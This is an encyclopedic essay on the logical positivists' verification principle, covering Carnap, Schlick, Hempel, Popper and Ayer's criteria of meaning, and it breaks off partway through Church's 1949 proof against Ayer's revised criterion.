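# The verification principle and the limits of tying meaning to what can be checked

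## What the verification principle said and what it was for

The verification principle is the thesis that a statement is cognitively meaningful, or capable of being true or false, only if logic and the meanings of its words settle whether it is true, or if experience could in principle count for or against it. On this view, a sentence that meets neither condition makes no claim, though it may comfort or stir a listener. Members of the Vienna Circle, a discussion group of philosophers, mathematicians and scientists in Austria, worked out the principle in the late 1920s and early 1930s. They used it chiefly against metaphysics, by which they meant claims to insight into matters beyond the reach of any science. It became the most notorious doctrine of logical positivism, also called logical empiricism, but by the early 1960s most philosophers had stopped looking for a workable version of it.

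### The Circle and the disputes it wanted to end

Moritz Schlick, a philosopher with a doctorate in physics, took up a chair at the University of Vienna in 1922. From 1924 to 1936 he led the Vienna Circle's discussions on the philosophy of science, often weekly in term time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vienna Circle* (2006) lists among the members the mathematician Hans Hahn, the physicist Philipp Frank, the social scientist Otto Neurath, Schlick's student Friedrich Waismann and, from 1926, the philosopher and logician Rudolf Carnap. Carnap, Hahn and Neurath published a manifesto in 1929, and a year later the group took over a journal and renamed it *Erkenntnis* ("Knowledge"). The Circle soon broke up. Hahn died in 1934, a student shot Schlick dead at the university in 1936, and political persecution drove most of the others abroad.

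The verification principle was meant to end disputes like the one Carnap imagined in *The Meaning Criterion*, part of a short book of 1928 on pseudo-problems in philosophy. Two geographers go to Africa to find out whether a certain mountain exists or is only a legend. One is a realist, who believes that physical things exist independently of anyone's perception, and the other is an idealist, who believes that only perceptions are real. They agree on whether the mountain is there, where it stands, what shape it has and how high it is. They disagree only when they stop talking as geographers, and the realist adds that the mountain is also real while the idealist denies it. Carnap concluded that they were not disputing any fact, because neither proposes an observation that would favour his side.

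The Circle had its own reasons for caring about such cases. By the early twentieth century physics, biology and the social sciences had separated from philosophy, and psychology was starting to, so philosophers had to say what remained for them to do. One answer at the time was that they had access to something deeper than evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Empiricism*, the Circle and its allies disliked this answer, and their dislike was political, because they saw unscientific thinking in theology, in the racial hatreds of the day and in received ideas about property and the proper roles of men and women. A test that could disqualify a claim without refuting it would clearly have appealed to them.

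Philosophers had attacked metaphysics long before the Vienna Circle. The English philosopher A. J. Ayer, who visited the Circle as a young man, quoted David Hume's advice to burn any book that contained neither mathematics nor experimental reasoning, and added that Kant had also denied that human understanding could get beyond possible experience. In his introduction to *Logical Positivism*, Ayer (1959) said the Circle's case against metaphysics was new because it rested on what anyone could say rather than on what anyone could know. Carnap (1932) drew the same contrast in *The Elimination of Metaphysics Through Logical Analysis of Language*. Earlier opponents had called metaphysical doctrines false, uncertain, or a waste of time, and so had still accepted that the metaphysician was making a claim, which Carnap denied. Schlick made the point more politely, writing that the empiricist does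 not contradict the metaphysician but tells him, "I don't understand you."

### Sorting statements

The principle depends on dividing statements into two classes, analytic and synthetic. A statement is analytic if logic or the meanings of its words make it true, as with "every bachelor is unmarried". In Ayer's example, someone who hears that lions either are or are not carnivorous learns nothing about lions. Nor does someone who hears that they both are and are not carnivorous, since a contradiction rules out every possibility, including the actual one. "Lions are carnivorous" is synthetic because it is neither analytic nor contradictory, and finding out whether it is true requires observing lions.

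Ludwig Wittgenstein had supplied the logic behind this in his *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* of 1921. A set of *n* elementary statements, each of which may be true or false, allows 2ⁿ combinations of truth and falsehood. The meaning of any compound statement built from them lies in which combinations make it true. "*p* or *q*" is true in three of the four combinations and false only when both *p* and *q* are false. "*p* or not *p*" is true in every combination, so it carries no information about the world.

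The Circle classed all of logic and mathematics as analytic. This let its members keep mathematics, which nobody tests by observation, while holding that all other knowledge comes from experience. They also denied that any further class of truths existed. Kant had thought that people could know some synthetic truths without experience, with Euclidean geometry as a leading example. The Circle replied that relativity theory had shown Euclidean geometry to be false of physical space.

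Cognitive meaning is whatever in a sentence determines whether it is true or false, and emotive meaning is the feeling the sentence expresses or arouses. "Dinner is at seven" has cognitive meaning, because it would be false if dinner were at eight. "Hurrah, dinner!" expresses pleasure and makes no claim that could be false. A single sentence can carry both kinds of meaning. In 1928 Carnap gave the example of someone who says "that bench is small" while picturing a green bench, hearing a musical tone in his head and feeling cheerful. The speaker could add the claim that the bench is green, which might be false, but he could not add the tone or the cheerfulness, because they are not facts about the bench.

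In *Verificationism and (Some of) its Discontents* (2019), the historian of philosophy Thomas Uebel points out that the Circle did not dismiss emotive meaning as unimportant, though he thinks many critics have read contempt into the distinction. Carnap thought that metaphysical writing expresses an attitude to life, and objected only that it takes the form of a theory. Schlick insisted that the opponent of metaphysics feels the same things under a starry sky as anyone else, but declines to report the feeling as a discovery about transcendent reality.

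An observation sentence states that a named object has or lacks a property that direct observation could detect, such as "this towel is wet" or "the Eiffel Tower is taller than the buildings near it". Carl Hempel, a Berlin philosopher close to the Circle, gave this definition. In *The Empiricist Criterion of Meaning* (1950), he counted "green", "soft" and "liquid" as words for observable properties, and "radioactive" and "introvert" as words for unobservable ones. An observation sentence can be false, and nobody has to be able to check it. Hempel's example was that the largest dinosaur on exhibit in a New York museum had a blue tongue. This qualifies because people can see whether a tongue is blue, even though nobody ever saw that one.

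Hempel's definition is tidier than anything the Circle had around 1930. Its members disagreed about whether the basic reports of observation concern the speaker's private sensations or public objects, and those who chose sensations had trouble explaining how two people could understand each other. But both sides agreed that a synthetic statement gets its meaning from some connection with such reports. They and their successors spent the next twenty years debating whether the reports must prove the statement, refute it, or merely give it some support.

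### Carnap on "the nothing"

In 1929 Martin Heidegger gave his inaugural lecture at Freiburg, "What Is Metaphysics?", and announced in it that *das Nichts selbst nichtet*: the nothing itself nothings. Carnap had attended the conference at Davos that year at which Heidegger debated the philosopher Ernst Cassirer, and the University of Pittsburgh holds Carnap's annotated copy of the lecture. He made it the main exhibit of *The Elimination of Metaphysics*. (English reprints date the paper to 1932, while the German original, *Überwindung der Metaphysik durch logische Analyse der Sprache*, stands in the 1931 volume of *Erkenntnis*.)

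Carnap began by observing that a language has a vocabulary and rules for combining words, so nonsense can arise in two ways. Someone may use a word that has no meaning, or combine meaningful words in a way that yields no statement. "Caesar is a prime number" is nonsense of the second kind, and it passes for a sentence only because ordinary grammar does not separate words for people from words for numbers. Carnap called both results pseudo-statements. He accused Heidegger of producing both kinds, and the distinction matters because only one of the charges has anything to do with verification.

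The complaint about grammar is that ordinary language lets speakers treat "nothing" as a name. If someone asks what is outside and hears "rain is outside", it makes sense to ask what else we know about this rain. The answer "nothing is outside" seems to have the same form, so a speaker may go on to ask "what about this nothing?" The likeness is an accident of ordinary language. In logical notation, "rain is outside" is Ou(*r*), which applies a predicate to something named *r*. "Nothing is outside" is ¬∃*x* Ou(*x*), which means that there is no *x* that is outside. This formula contains no name for a thing called "nothing", so the further question has no subject, and nobody could even write it in a properly built language. Carnap thought "the nothing nothings" doubly senseless because it uses "nothing" as a noun and then invents a verb to go with it.

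This argument does not depend on the verification principle or on any other premise about experience. A sympathetic reader of Heidegger can try to answer it by treating "the nothing" as a real name or description of something. Carnap considered whether Heidegger might be using the word for some emotional condition that anxiety reveals. He ruled this out because the passage opens by promising to investigate being only and "nothing else", where "nothing" plainly has its usual sense. But one sentence may not fix the sense of the word for a whole lecture. *Heidegger's Logico-Semantic Strikeback* (2015) defends a reading in the style of Bertrand Russell on which Heidegger's sentence has no fault of logic or meaning, and concludes that the real controversy is over whether it is true.

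That defence does not answer Carnap's complaint about evidence, which he introduced with an invented word, "teavy". Suppose a man claims that some things are teavy and others are not. When asked how to tell them apart, he says that teaviness has no empirical signs and remains an eternal secret to the finite human mind. Carnap concluded that the man has given the word no meaning, whatever images and feelings he connects with it. The same problem arises for Heidegger's verb, even after the grammar is corrected. If no observation bears on whether the nothing nothings, then on Carnap's view the sentence is meaningless. This charge relies on the verification principle, so it is only as strong as the principle itself.

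The most famous application of the principle is therefore a muddy one, since much of its force comes from a point about the word "nothing". Carnap had given a clearer case in 1928. He imagined someone saying "Jupiter sits in this cloud" and adding that neither the look of the cloud nor any other perceptible sign would reveal him. The sentence is grammatical and lacks only evidence. Carnap put it first in a series that continued with "this rock is sad", "this triangle is virtuous" and "Berlin horse blue", and ended with a string of random marks. He said that anyone who accepted the Jupiter sentence as meaningful would struggle to draw a line further down except arbitrarily. That seems too quick, because most people have some idea of what it would be for an unseen god to sit in a cloud, but no idea of what it would be for a triangle to be virtuous.

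### From 1928 to 1936

The idea behind the principle was older than the Circle: the physicist Ernst Mach had written in 1883 that science has no concern with matters that can be neither confirmed nor refuted. In 1928 Carnap turned this idea into a criterion of meaning, using three definitions. An experience supports a statement if the statement reports the content of that experience, or follows from such a report together with earlier experience, by deduction or induction. A statement is testable if someone can specify conditions under which an experience supporting it or its negation would occur. A statement has factual content if such an experience is at least conceivable and someone can describe what it would be like.

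Carnap required a meaningful sentence to have factual content, but not to be testable. "There is a three-legged table in the next room" is testable, because one can go and look. "There is a certain red whose sight causes terror" is not testable, because nobody knows how to find that shade. It is still meaningful, because anyone can describe the experience that would support it: seeing a red and feeling terror at it. Carnap wanted to be as liberal as the most liberal physicist or historian, so that no sentence's failure could be blamed on too strict a standard.

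Wittgenstein arrived at a stricter view. He told Schlick and Waismann on 22 December 1929 that the sense of a proposition is its verification, and on 2 January 1930 he spoke of the *method* of its verification. He also rejected the idea that we can never be quite sure of a proposition, and said that if he could never completely verify a proposition, he had meant nothing by it. Waismann wrote up these views as a set of "Theses" for the Circle, and Schlick adopted them, sometimes word for word. Wittgenstein himself did not hold them for long. Hymers (2005), in *Going around the Vienna Circle*, dates his verificationism to about 1929–30 and argues that, unlike the Circle's, it was not an attempt to reduce all statements to some basic kind. *Verificationism and the transition* extends the period to 1932.

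English-speaking readers mostly met the principle through Ayer, who spent some months in Vienna in 1932 and 1933, while Carnap and Neurath were away. He published *Language, Truth and Logic* in 1936, and it sold very well after the Second World War. Ayer applied the criterion only to synthetic statements and required only that experience could in principle confirm them, but every sentence turned out to satisfy his formal definition. Many later critics have treated his book as the doctrine of the whole Circle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as regrettable.

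### Three theses that are easily confused

Carnap's criterion and Wittgenstein's remark are different theses, and people often run both of them together with a more modest one about knowledge. Set out side by side they are:

- The principle of empiricism, as Hempel called it: a statement expresses knowledge only if it is analytic or empirical evidence has actually borne it out.
- The verification principle: a statement is cognitively meaningful only if it is analytic or contradictory, or could in principle be tested by experience.
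- The verification theory of meaning: the meaning of a synthetic statement is the method of its verification.

Presumably no evidence survives of whether it rained, on the day the emperor Augustus died, at the spot where the Eiffel Tower now stands. The principle of empiricism therefore implies that nobody knows whether it did. The statement that it rained is still meaningful under the verification principle, because someone standing there could have observed whether it was raining. The verification theory of meaning adds that the statement's meaning consists in the ways in which someone could have established it.

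The verification theory of meaning entails the verification principle, because if the meaning of a synthetic statement is its method of verification, a synthetic statement with no such method has no meaning. The principle does not entail the theory. Testability might mark out the meaningful statements without being their meaning, just as litmus paper can show that a liquid is acid without telling anyone what acidity is. According to Uebel, stating the meaning of a sentence on the verification theory requires giving conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for its verification, but showing that the sentence is meaningful requires describing only one thing that would establish it, or one thing whose absence would refute it.

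The principle of empiricism does not entail the verification principle. The philosopher W. T. Stace argued this in an article called "Positivism", and Hempel reported the argument in a footnote and agreed with it. Someone can hold that only tested claims amount to knowledge and also that some untestable claims are true or false, though we shall never know which. The verification principle goes further because it allows no meaningful statements beyond what we could come to know. It does not entail the principle of empiricism either, since someone could grant that every meaningful synthetic statement is testable and still claim to know a few of them by intuition, before any test.

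Stace's point matters because the principle of empiricism is much easier to believe than the verification principle, and a reader who accepts the first may assume that the second follows. Carnap did try to supply the missing argument. He imagined an opponent who concedes that no human being can verify metaphysical statements, but offers them as conjectures about what a being with higher powers would tell us. Carnap answered that such a being could teach us things. It might prove a theorem or announce a new law of nature, and we could check the result, just as a blind man can test the whole of physics. But if it told us something we could not verify, he said, we could not understand it either. The principle of empiricism does not contain this last claim about understanding, and someone in Stace's position has no reason yet to grant it.

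On Uebel's reading, Carnap proposed a criterion of meaningfulness and Wittgenstein a theory of meaning, but neither they nor their colleagues in the Circle always distinguished the two. In 1932, for example, Carnap wrote that a word's meaning is already contained in its criterion of application, which sounds like Wittgenstein's view. The distinction matters for anyone trying to refute the principle, because an argument that refutes the theory of meaning may not refute the criterion.

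### Disagreement inside the Circle

Defenders of the verification principle never shared a single doctrine that critics could refute. They agreed that a statement could be meaningful without anyone having verified it, as long as it could in principle be verified, but they disagreed about what "could in principle" meant. Schlick required only that a procedure of verification be logically conceivable, so he eventually counted talk of survival after death as meaningful. By the mid-1930s, Carnap required that the laws of nature allow the test. Schlick was concerned with the language people actually speak, while Carnap was concerned with artificial languages whose rules he could set himself. By then Carnap also presented empiricism as a proposal about how to build the language of science, which changes what it would take to show him wrong.

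The deepest split was over Wittgenstein's demand for complete verification. Carnap seems to have accepted it in 1930. But a law of nature covers an unlimited number of cases, and no finite number of observations can prove it, so under that demand the laws of physics are not meaningful statements. Carnap later dated the opposition to this result to "about 1931". He, Hahn, Frank and Neurath, the so-called left wing of the Circle, returned to requiring less than proof, and Hahn said in public lectures in 1932 that scientific hypotheses are meaningful in the full sense. Schlick kept Wittgenstein's demand, accepted that laws are neither true nor false, and proposed treating them as instructions for forming statements about particular cases.

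## Conclusive verification and the statements it wrongly excludes

Hempel stated the demand for complete verification precisely in 1950, when hardly anyone still defended it, to show what was wrong with it. His essay in *Logical Positivism* concerns empirical meaning, the kind of cognitive meaning that a synthetic sentence has. The requirement he examined grants empirical meaning to every non-analytic sentence that follows logically from a finite, consistent set of observation sentences, and to no other sentence.

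A sentence follows logically from others when it cannot be false while they are all true. "That dinosaur's tongue was blue or black" follows from the observation sentence "that dinosaur's tongue was blue", so it meets the criterion. Hempel included the two provisos because the criterion would otherwise admit too much. Any set of premises entails every analytic sentence, because an analytic sentence cannot be false. An inconsistent pair such as "this towel is wet" and "this towel is not wet" entails every sentence, including "the absolute is perfect", Hempel's stock example of a meaningless sentence.

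### What "in principle" allows

Hempel called this a requirement of complete verifiability "in principle", a phrase that can mean at least three things. A check is practically possible if someone can now carry it out. It is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. It is logically possible if someone can describe the check and its result without contradiction.

In *Experience and meaning* (1934), the American philosopher C. I. Lewis pressed the Vienna Circle to clarify its verification principle. He described a growing habit of asking "What do you mean?" and accepting only an answer in terms of experience. He also discussed an argument, which he attributed to no one, that a claim is meaningful only if someone can verify it decisively, that verification happens only in the speaker's present experience, and that nobody can therefore mean anything beyond what he is experiencing now.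 Schlick replied to Lewis in *Meaning and verification* (1936) that this argument confuses "verifiable" with "verified". When someone asked him how to verify a statement about the future, he said one could wait for the event to happen.

Practical possibility is much too narrow a standard. According to Hempel, empiricists at first meant to admit only evidence that the speaker, and perhaps his contemporaries, could observe in their lifetimes. That would exclude statements about the dinosaur's tongue, and presumably much of geology and ancient history. In 1936, when nobody had seen the far side of the moon, it would also have excluded statements about that. Schlick thought it absurd to call such statements nonsense. He said they would be meaningful even if the laws of nature made travel there impossible, because one can describe what a person behind the moon would see or touch.

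Schlick had two reasons for rejecting physical possibility as well. We do not know all the laws of nature for certain, so our judgments about what they allow vary in certainty. He was sure he could lift a book, thought he could lift a table, doubted he could lift a billiard table, and was certain he could not lift a car. If meaning depended on judgments like these, a sentence could be more or less meaningful. He also pointed out that we have to understand a sentence before we can investigate whether testing it is physically possible.

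If a verifying result must be compatible with the laws of nature, the principle also excludes every sentence that contradicts a law. "Rivers flow uphill", which Schlick used as an example of a meaningful falsehood, would be meaningless. Carnap tied the criterion to the laws of nature but avoided this result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counted a statement as meaningful if there was a possible procedure for either confirming or disconfirming it, and the claim about rivers can be disconfirmed by watching one.

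Schlick required only that verification be logically possible, a condition that many statements meet. He said he could easily imagine watching the funeral of his own body and continuing to exist without one. He therefore considered survival after death an empirical hypothesis, and his method for verifying it was "Wait until you die!" Lewis had objected that no scientific experiment could disprove the hypothesis. Schlick replied that the living might also find evidence for it, if they observed phenomena best explained by invisible survivors, though he found the reports from séances ridiculous. He held that anyone who placed the souls of the dead in a "supercelestial space" beyond all perception would have to define that space so that some way of reaching it could at least be described.

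On the narrowest reading, a statement about the colour of an extinct animal's tongue is meaningless, while on Schlick's reading even a central religious doctrine counts as a hypothesis about experience. His version excludes a statement only if the speaker rules out every describable sign of it, as the man in Carnap's example does when he says that Jupiter sits undetectably in a cloud. Many metaphysicians could meet Schlick's standard by describing an experience that would settle the matter, however unlikely that experience was.

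Schlick's version has a more serious weakness. He called a fact logically possible if a sentence that obeys the rules of our language could describe it, and he concluded that "Expressibility and verifiability are one and the same thing." This makes verifiability hard to use as a test of whether a sentence expresses anything, because we must already know whether the description of a verification makes sense to find out whether that verification is logically possible. Schlick did say that the rules of language ultimately lead back to acts of pointing, as when an adult shows a child something blue and says "blue".

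Hempel's version is easier to apply because it depends only on what a given stock of observation sentences entails. Logic alone can then settle whether a sentence is verifiable. Russell had complained that the verifiability of a proposition is itself unverifiable. Hempel replied that a statement of the form "sentence *S* is verifiable" is either analytic or contradictory, since it depends only on whether someone could formulate observation sentences that entail *S*.

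### Laws, solvents and white ravens

Laws of nature cannot be conclusively verified, even on the most generous reading of "in principle". One example is "all copper conducts electricity", written in logical notation as ∀*x*(*Cx* → *Ex*), which means that for every *x*, if *x* is copper, then *x* conducts. For simplicity, assume that people can directly observe both that something is copper and that it conducts. If observers have tested *n* pieces and found that every one conducts, all their reports could be true even if piece *n* + 1 does not conduct. The reports therefore do not entail the law, however large *n* is.

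The argument holds even if observers are infallible. If they had tested every piece of copper that ever exists, they would still need the premise that they had missed none, which is another universal statement. The law is not analytic either, so it has no empirical meaning under Hempel's requirement.

Sentences that combine "all" and "some" do even worse, because observation may be unable to either prove or refute them. Hempel's example was that for every substance there is some solvent. To prove it, a chemist would have to examine every substance. To refute it, he would have to show that some substance has no solvent, which would mean trying every possible solvent on it. Chemists can still gather evidence about the claim.

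In *Testability and Meaning*, Carnap (1937) worked out the general pattern by sorting sentences according to the order in which "all" and "some" occur at the front. He assumed that the remaining words stand for observable properties or reduce to words that do, which also applies to the examples below.

| Form | Example | Can finite observation prove it? | Can finite observation refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
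| Neither "all" nor "some" | This raven is white | Yes | Yes |
| All | All copper conducts | No | Yes |
| Some | There is a white raven | Yes | No |
| All, then some | Every substance has a solvent | No | No |
| Some, then all | Some liquid dissolves every substance | No | No |

The series continues without end, to forms such as "for every point *x* there is a point *y* such that for every point *z* ...". Carnap proved that observation can fully establish neither a sentence that combines "every" and "there is" in this way nor its denial. A language in which observation can completely settle every sentence must therefore exclude unrestricted generalizations. Carnap called such a language "molecular". It contains sentences about named things, and compounds of those sentences formed with words like "and", "or" and "not".

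The most damaging objection to Hempel's requirement, also in the table, is that it can count a statement as meaningful but its denial as meaningless. "There is a white raven" passes because it follows from an observation sentence about one particular bird. Its denial, "nothing is a white raven", is a universal statement about everything in the universe, so it fails for the same reason as the law about copper.

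A philosopher might accept that scientific laws are meaningless, but it is hard to see how anyone could accept that a meaningful sentence has a meaningless denial. If "there is a white raven" is false, its denial is true, and a true sentence cannot be meaningless. Someone who wants to keep the requirement of conclusive verification must therefore change the logic. They might give up the principle that the denial of a true sentence is false and the denial of a false sentence is true. Or they might deny that "nothing is *P*" is equivalent to "it is not the case that something is *P*", but they would still have to explain what finite observation could verify the second sentence.

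Hempel compared that last option to intuitionism, a school in the philosophy of mathematics that ties the truth of a mathematical statement to our having a proof of it. The comparison is loose, because standard intuitionistic logic keeps this equivalence. It does not allow the step from "not everything is *P*" to "something is not *P*". Hempel's verdict does not depend on the comparison. He abandoned the criterion because he thought it had too many other faults to justify such drastic changes to logic.

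A natural repair is to call a sentence meaningful if finite observation could establish either it or its denial. Schlick's wording sometimes suggests this, since he identified the meaning of a sentence with the way it can be "verified (or falsified)". The repaired criterion admits the law about copper and gives a sentence and its denial the same status. But it still excludes "every substance has a solvent" and every other sentence that essentially combines "all" and "some", and with them a large part of science.

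### Complete falsifiability

Hempel also considered the opposite requirement, that some possible set of observations would refute the sentence. More precisely, the sentence's denial must not be analytic and must follow from some finite, consistent class of observation sentences. "All copper conducts" now passes, since one piece of copper that did not conduct would refute it.

The failures turn up on the other side. "There exists at least one unicorn" is now meaningless, because no finite search proves that there are none. Mixed sentences fail as before, and "everything is *P*" passes while its denial, "something is not *P*", does not. So the same conflict with logic returns. (Both requirements also admit some compounds of a testable sentence and a meaningless one.)

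Ayer's example in the introduction to *Logical Positivism* was the abominable snowman. We may say that there are no abominable snowmen, because finding one would refute us, but we may not say that there are some. We may say that there is one at a particular place and time, because others can go there and look. Scientists often try to make existence claims specific in this way. Urbain Le Verrier, for example, calculated the position of Neptune before anyone had identified it, and so gave astronomers a place to look. But the claim that there is another planet somewhere was surely meaningful before his calculation.

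Karl Popper, a philosopher in Vienna who knew several members of the Circle but never belonged to it, proposed falsifiability to separate empirical science from logic and mathematics on one side and metaphysics on the other. People often attribute a falsifiability criterion of meaning to him, but in *Realism and the Aim of Science* he stated that he did not attempt to draw a line between sense and nonsense. Carnap remarked in 1937 that Popper was cautious enough to call purely existential sentences non-empirical and metaphysical, but not meaningless.

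In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper preferred refutation to proof because he thought inductive logic, the supposed logic of arguing from observed cases to general laws, faced insurmountable difficulties. A contrary case can refute a law by deduction alone, so a method based on refutation seemed to let science do without induction.

The objection about denial therefore does much less harm to Popper than to a falsifiability theory of meaning. He can call "there are no abominable snowmen" scientific and "there are abominable snowmen" metaphysical, while allowing that exactly one of them is true. No law of logic requires the denial of a scientific statement to be scientific. The classification is awkward but not contradictory, and Ayer complained that it brings the frontiers of metaphysics "rather close".

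### Schlick's rules and Hahn's hypotheses

Schlick treated laws as instructions, which let him keep requiring complete verification without calling physics nonsense. As Carnap quotes him, he argued in 1931 that a genuine assertion must allow definitive verification, and that a law only has the grammatical form of an ordinary sentence. He credited the idea to Wittgenstein. On this view, "all copper conducts" is an instruction to move from the established statement "this wire is copper" to the statement "this wire conducts", which an investigator can then test on the wire. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey held a very similar view and called such generalizations rules for judging.

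The proposal was attractive because it seemed to dispose of Hume's problem of how a limited number of observations can justify a universal statement. Schlick agreed with Hume that laws have no logical justification, and explained that they could have none because they are not genuine statements. The proposal also had an advantage over Carnap's earlier way of fitting laws into a molecular language, which was to treat a law as a record of the experiences from which people infer it. If "all copper conducts" only records past experiences, it implies nothing about the next piece of copper, whereas an investigator can use a rule to predict how that piece will behave.

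Carnap objected that physicists do not treat laws as rules. They join laws to one another and to particular statements with "and", "or" and "if". A physicist may say that either the law is false or the instrument is faulty. That makes sense if the law is a statement, but an instruction cannot be false, so it cannot take the law's place in the sentence. Schlick would have to translate all such reasoning into talk about which instructions to follow. Carnap did not claim that this was impossible. By 1937 he regarded the matter as a choice between languages, and he recommended one with general statements because it was more convenient and closer to scientific practice.

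Schlick also has difficulty explaining what makes one rule better than another. "From 'this is copper', infer 'this conducts'" is a good rule, and "from 'this is copper', infer 'this is edible'" is a bad one. The obvious explanation, that the good rule never leads from a true statement to a false one, is itself a universal statement, and no finite number of successes entails it. Schlick could deny that this is a statement too and offer a rule for choosing rules instead, but he would then have to explain what makes that rule better than another.

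Not every generalization can become a rule of this kind. "Every substance has a solvent" can, because a chemist with a new substance can use it to infer that something dissolves the substance, and he could verify that by finding a solvent. "Some liquid dissolves every substance" cannot, because it does not name the liquid and so gives the chemist no instruction about any particular liquid or substance. The mathematician Hermann Weyl had views like Schlick's about universal judgments in mathematics. According to Carnap, Weyl thought that a purely existential judgment was not a proper judgment either, and compared it to a description of hidden treasure that leaves out its location.

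By 1936 Schlick himself had stopped insisting on proof. In a paper that year defending the hypothesis of survival after death, he conceded that nobody could establish it as absolutely true, but added that the same is true of all hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies this paper as the one in which he gave up conclusive verifiability. Giving it up removed his original reason for denying that laws are statements.

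Several years earlier, Hahn had taken the simpler course of letting the criterion accept less than conclusive support, which requires no change to logic or reinterpretation of physics. In an essay in *Logical Positivism* he wrote that we know from observation that heated bodies expand, though the next observation may show one that does not. If support of this kind is enough, the law about copper is meaningful because pieces of copper that conduct count in its favour. So is "nothing is a white raven", since every black raven we see supports it at least a little. Chemists can support the claim about solvents by finding solvents for more and more substances. Carnap later made confirmability his official criterion.

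Hahn's version, however, is much less exact. Logicians can prove whether a set of observation sentences entails a statement, which is how Hempel could show that the stricter requirements fail. Logicians had no comparable account of when observations support a statement without entailing it, and Ayer wrote in 1959 that nobody had yet formalized the notion adequately. Until someone does, a metaphysician can say that the order of nature supports "the absolute is perfect" and reasonably ask which rule of evidence he has broken.

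## Indirect verification and the proofs that it admits everything

Ayer tried to define weak support exactly without first working out a theory of evidence. Under the older requirement, observation sentences had to entail the statement in question. Ayer reversed this and asked which observation sentences the statement helps to entail. This is still a question of logic, so critics could examine his definition as strictly as the earlier ones. They showed that neither his criterion nor its replacement excludes any statement, whereas conclusive verification had excluded even the laws of physics.

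### Ayer's first criterion

Ayer, in *Language, Truth, and Logic* (1936, reprinted 1952), called a proposition verifiable in the strong sense if experience could establish it conclusively, and in the weak sense if experience could make it probable. He chose the weak sense because the strong sense would exclude both general laws and statements about the remote past, which can never be more than highly probable. He thought that nothing except a tautology can be more than a probable hypothesis, so requiring proof would rule out every factual statement. Some positivists had accepted that laws are nonsense but called them important nonsense. Ayer dismissed the word "important" as an attempt to hedge.

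Ayer did not believe in conclusive refutation either. According to *Ayer on the criterion of verifiability* (2004), a set of lecture notes, he held that an observation can contradict a generalization only together with auxiliary premises. For example, a wire that seems not to conduct refutes "all copper conducts" only if the wire is copper and the meter works. Gemes, in *Logical Content and Empirical Significance*, quotes Ayer's remark that an observation never confirms or discredits a single hypothesis, but "always a system of hypotheses". Ayer therefore included auxiliary premises in his definition.

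Under the 1936 criterion, a synthetic statement is meaningful if, combined with some auxiliary premises, it entails an observation sentence that those premises do not entail alone. For example, "this bar is magnetic" entails nothing observable by itself. Combined with the premise "if this bar is magnetic, the iron filings beside it will move towards it", it entails that the filings will move towards the bar. The premise alone does not entail this, because it would also be true if the bar were unmagnetized and the filings stayed where they were.

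Indirect verification admits the statements that were counterexamples to the stricter requirements. "All copper conducts", together with "this wire is copper", entails "this wire conducts". "Every substance has a solvent" needs a further premise, because "this substance has a solvent" is still an existence claim, but a chemist can add that if this substance has a solvent, it will dissolve in the beaker on the bench. Finite observation can neither prove nor refute "most apples are red", but that statement, together with "these five items are all the apples there are", entails that at least three of them are red.

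### The absolute and the apple

The 1936 criterion also counts "the absolute is perfect" as meaningful. Hempel showed this in *Logical Positivism* by adding the premise "if the absolute is perfect, then this apple is red". Together, the two sentences entail the observation "this apple is red", which the premise alone does not, and this is enough to satisfy the criterion. The same method works for any synthetic sentence, because one can always write a new premise that links it to an observation.

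*Ayer on the criterion of verifiability* credits this objection to Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford philosopher and historian of ideas, who made it in 1939. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*, Berlin belonged to a group that met in Oxford in the years after the book appeared, where Ayer defended and refined its positions. Ayer accepted the objection and explained it in the book's second edition.

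The arguments about the apple and the magnet both have the logical form "*S*; if *S* then *O*; therefore *O*." A physicist has good reasons to believe the premise about the filings, while nobody has any reason to believe the premise about the apple. But the 1936 criterion concerns only what follows from the auxiliary premises, not whether anyone has a reason to believe them.

Allowing only premises that somebody has already verified does not solve the problem. Carnap included a similar requirement in a 1935 book. As Gemes quotes him, we verify an indirectly verifiable proposition by checking what follows from it "with other already verified propositions". But standard logic counts "if *p* then *q*" as true whenever *q* is true, so anyone who sees that the apple is red has thereby verified "if the absolute is perfect, then this apple is red". He can add "the absolute is perfect", deduce that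 the apple is red, and report that what he deduced is true.

He has cheated, because his only ground for the premise was the colour he then pretended to predict. A good rule would require grounds for the premise that do not depend on the prediction. But to state that rule, Ayer would have needed to explain what makes one statement a ground for another, and he was hoping to do without that notion of support.

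### The repair of 1946

In the second edition Ayer kept the idea of auxiliary premises and restricted who may serve as one. His new criterion has two parts:

- A statement is **directly verifiable** if it is an observation statement, or if, together with one or more observation statements, it entails an observation statement that those others alone do not entail.
- A statement is **indirectly verifiable** if, together with certain other premises, it entails one or more directly verifiable statements that those premises alone do not entail. Each of the other premises must be analytic, or directly verifiable, or "capable of being independently established as indirectly verifiable".

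A synthetic statement is meaningful if it is directly or indirectly verifiable. "All copper conducts" is directly verifiable because, if we again treat being copper as observable, the only premise we need to add is the observation statement "this wire is copper". "This bar is magnetic" is indirectly verifiable, in two steps. Suppose that a magnetic bar, by definition, attracts any iron filings beside it. Together with this definition, "this bar is magnetic" entails that if there are filings beside this bar, they will move towards it. That conditional is not an observation statement, but it is directly verifiable, because if we add "there are filings beside this bar", we can deduce that they will move.

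Hempel explained that the second definition is not circular, even though its own conditions mention indirect verifiability, because it works in stages. We begin with analytic and directly verifiable statements and use them as premises to qualify further statements. We then use those as premises to qualify others, and so on, so no statement is used to qualify itself.

The premise "If the absolute is perfect, then this apple is red" no longer seems to be allowed. It is neither analytic nor directly verifiable, since adding "this apple is not red" yields only that the absolute is not perfect, which nobody can observe. The premise could still be used if someone established independently that it was indirectly verifiable, but it is hard to see at first how anyone could do that.

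### Church's proof

The American logician Alonzo Church reviewed the second edition in 1949 and showed in a few lines that the repair does not work. He assumed only that there are three observation sentences, O₁, O₂ and O₃, none of which entails either of the others. Let *S* be any sentence at all, and write ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not". Church formed the compound

(¬O₁ ∧ O₂) ∨ (O₃ ∧ ¬*S*)

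and argued as follows.

1. Suppose that the compound and O₁ are both true. O₁ makes the left-hand side false, so the right-hand side is true, and therefore O₃ is true. O₁ alone does not entail O₃. The compound is therefore directly verifiable, and Ayer's rules allow it as a premise.
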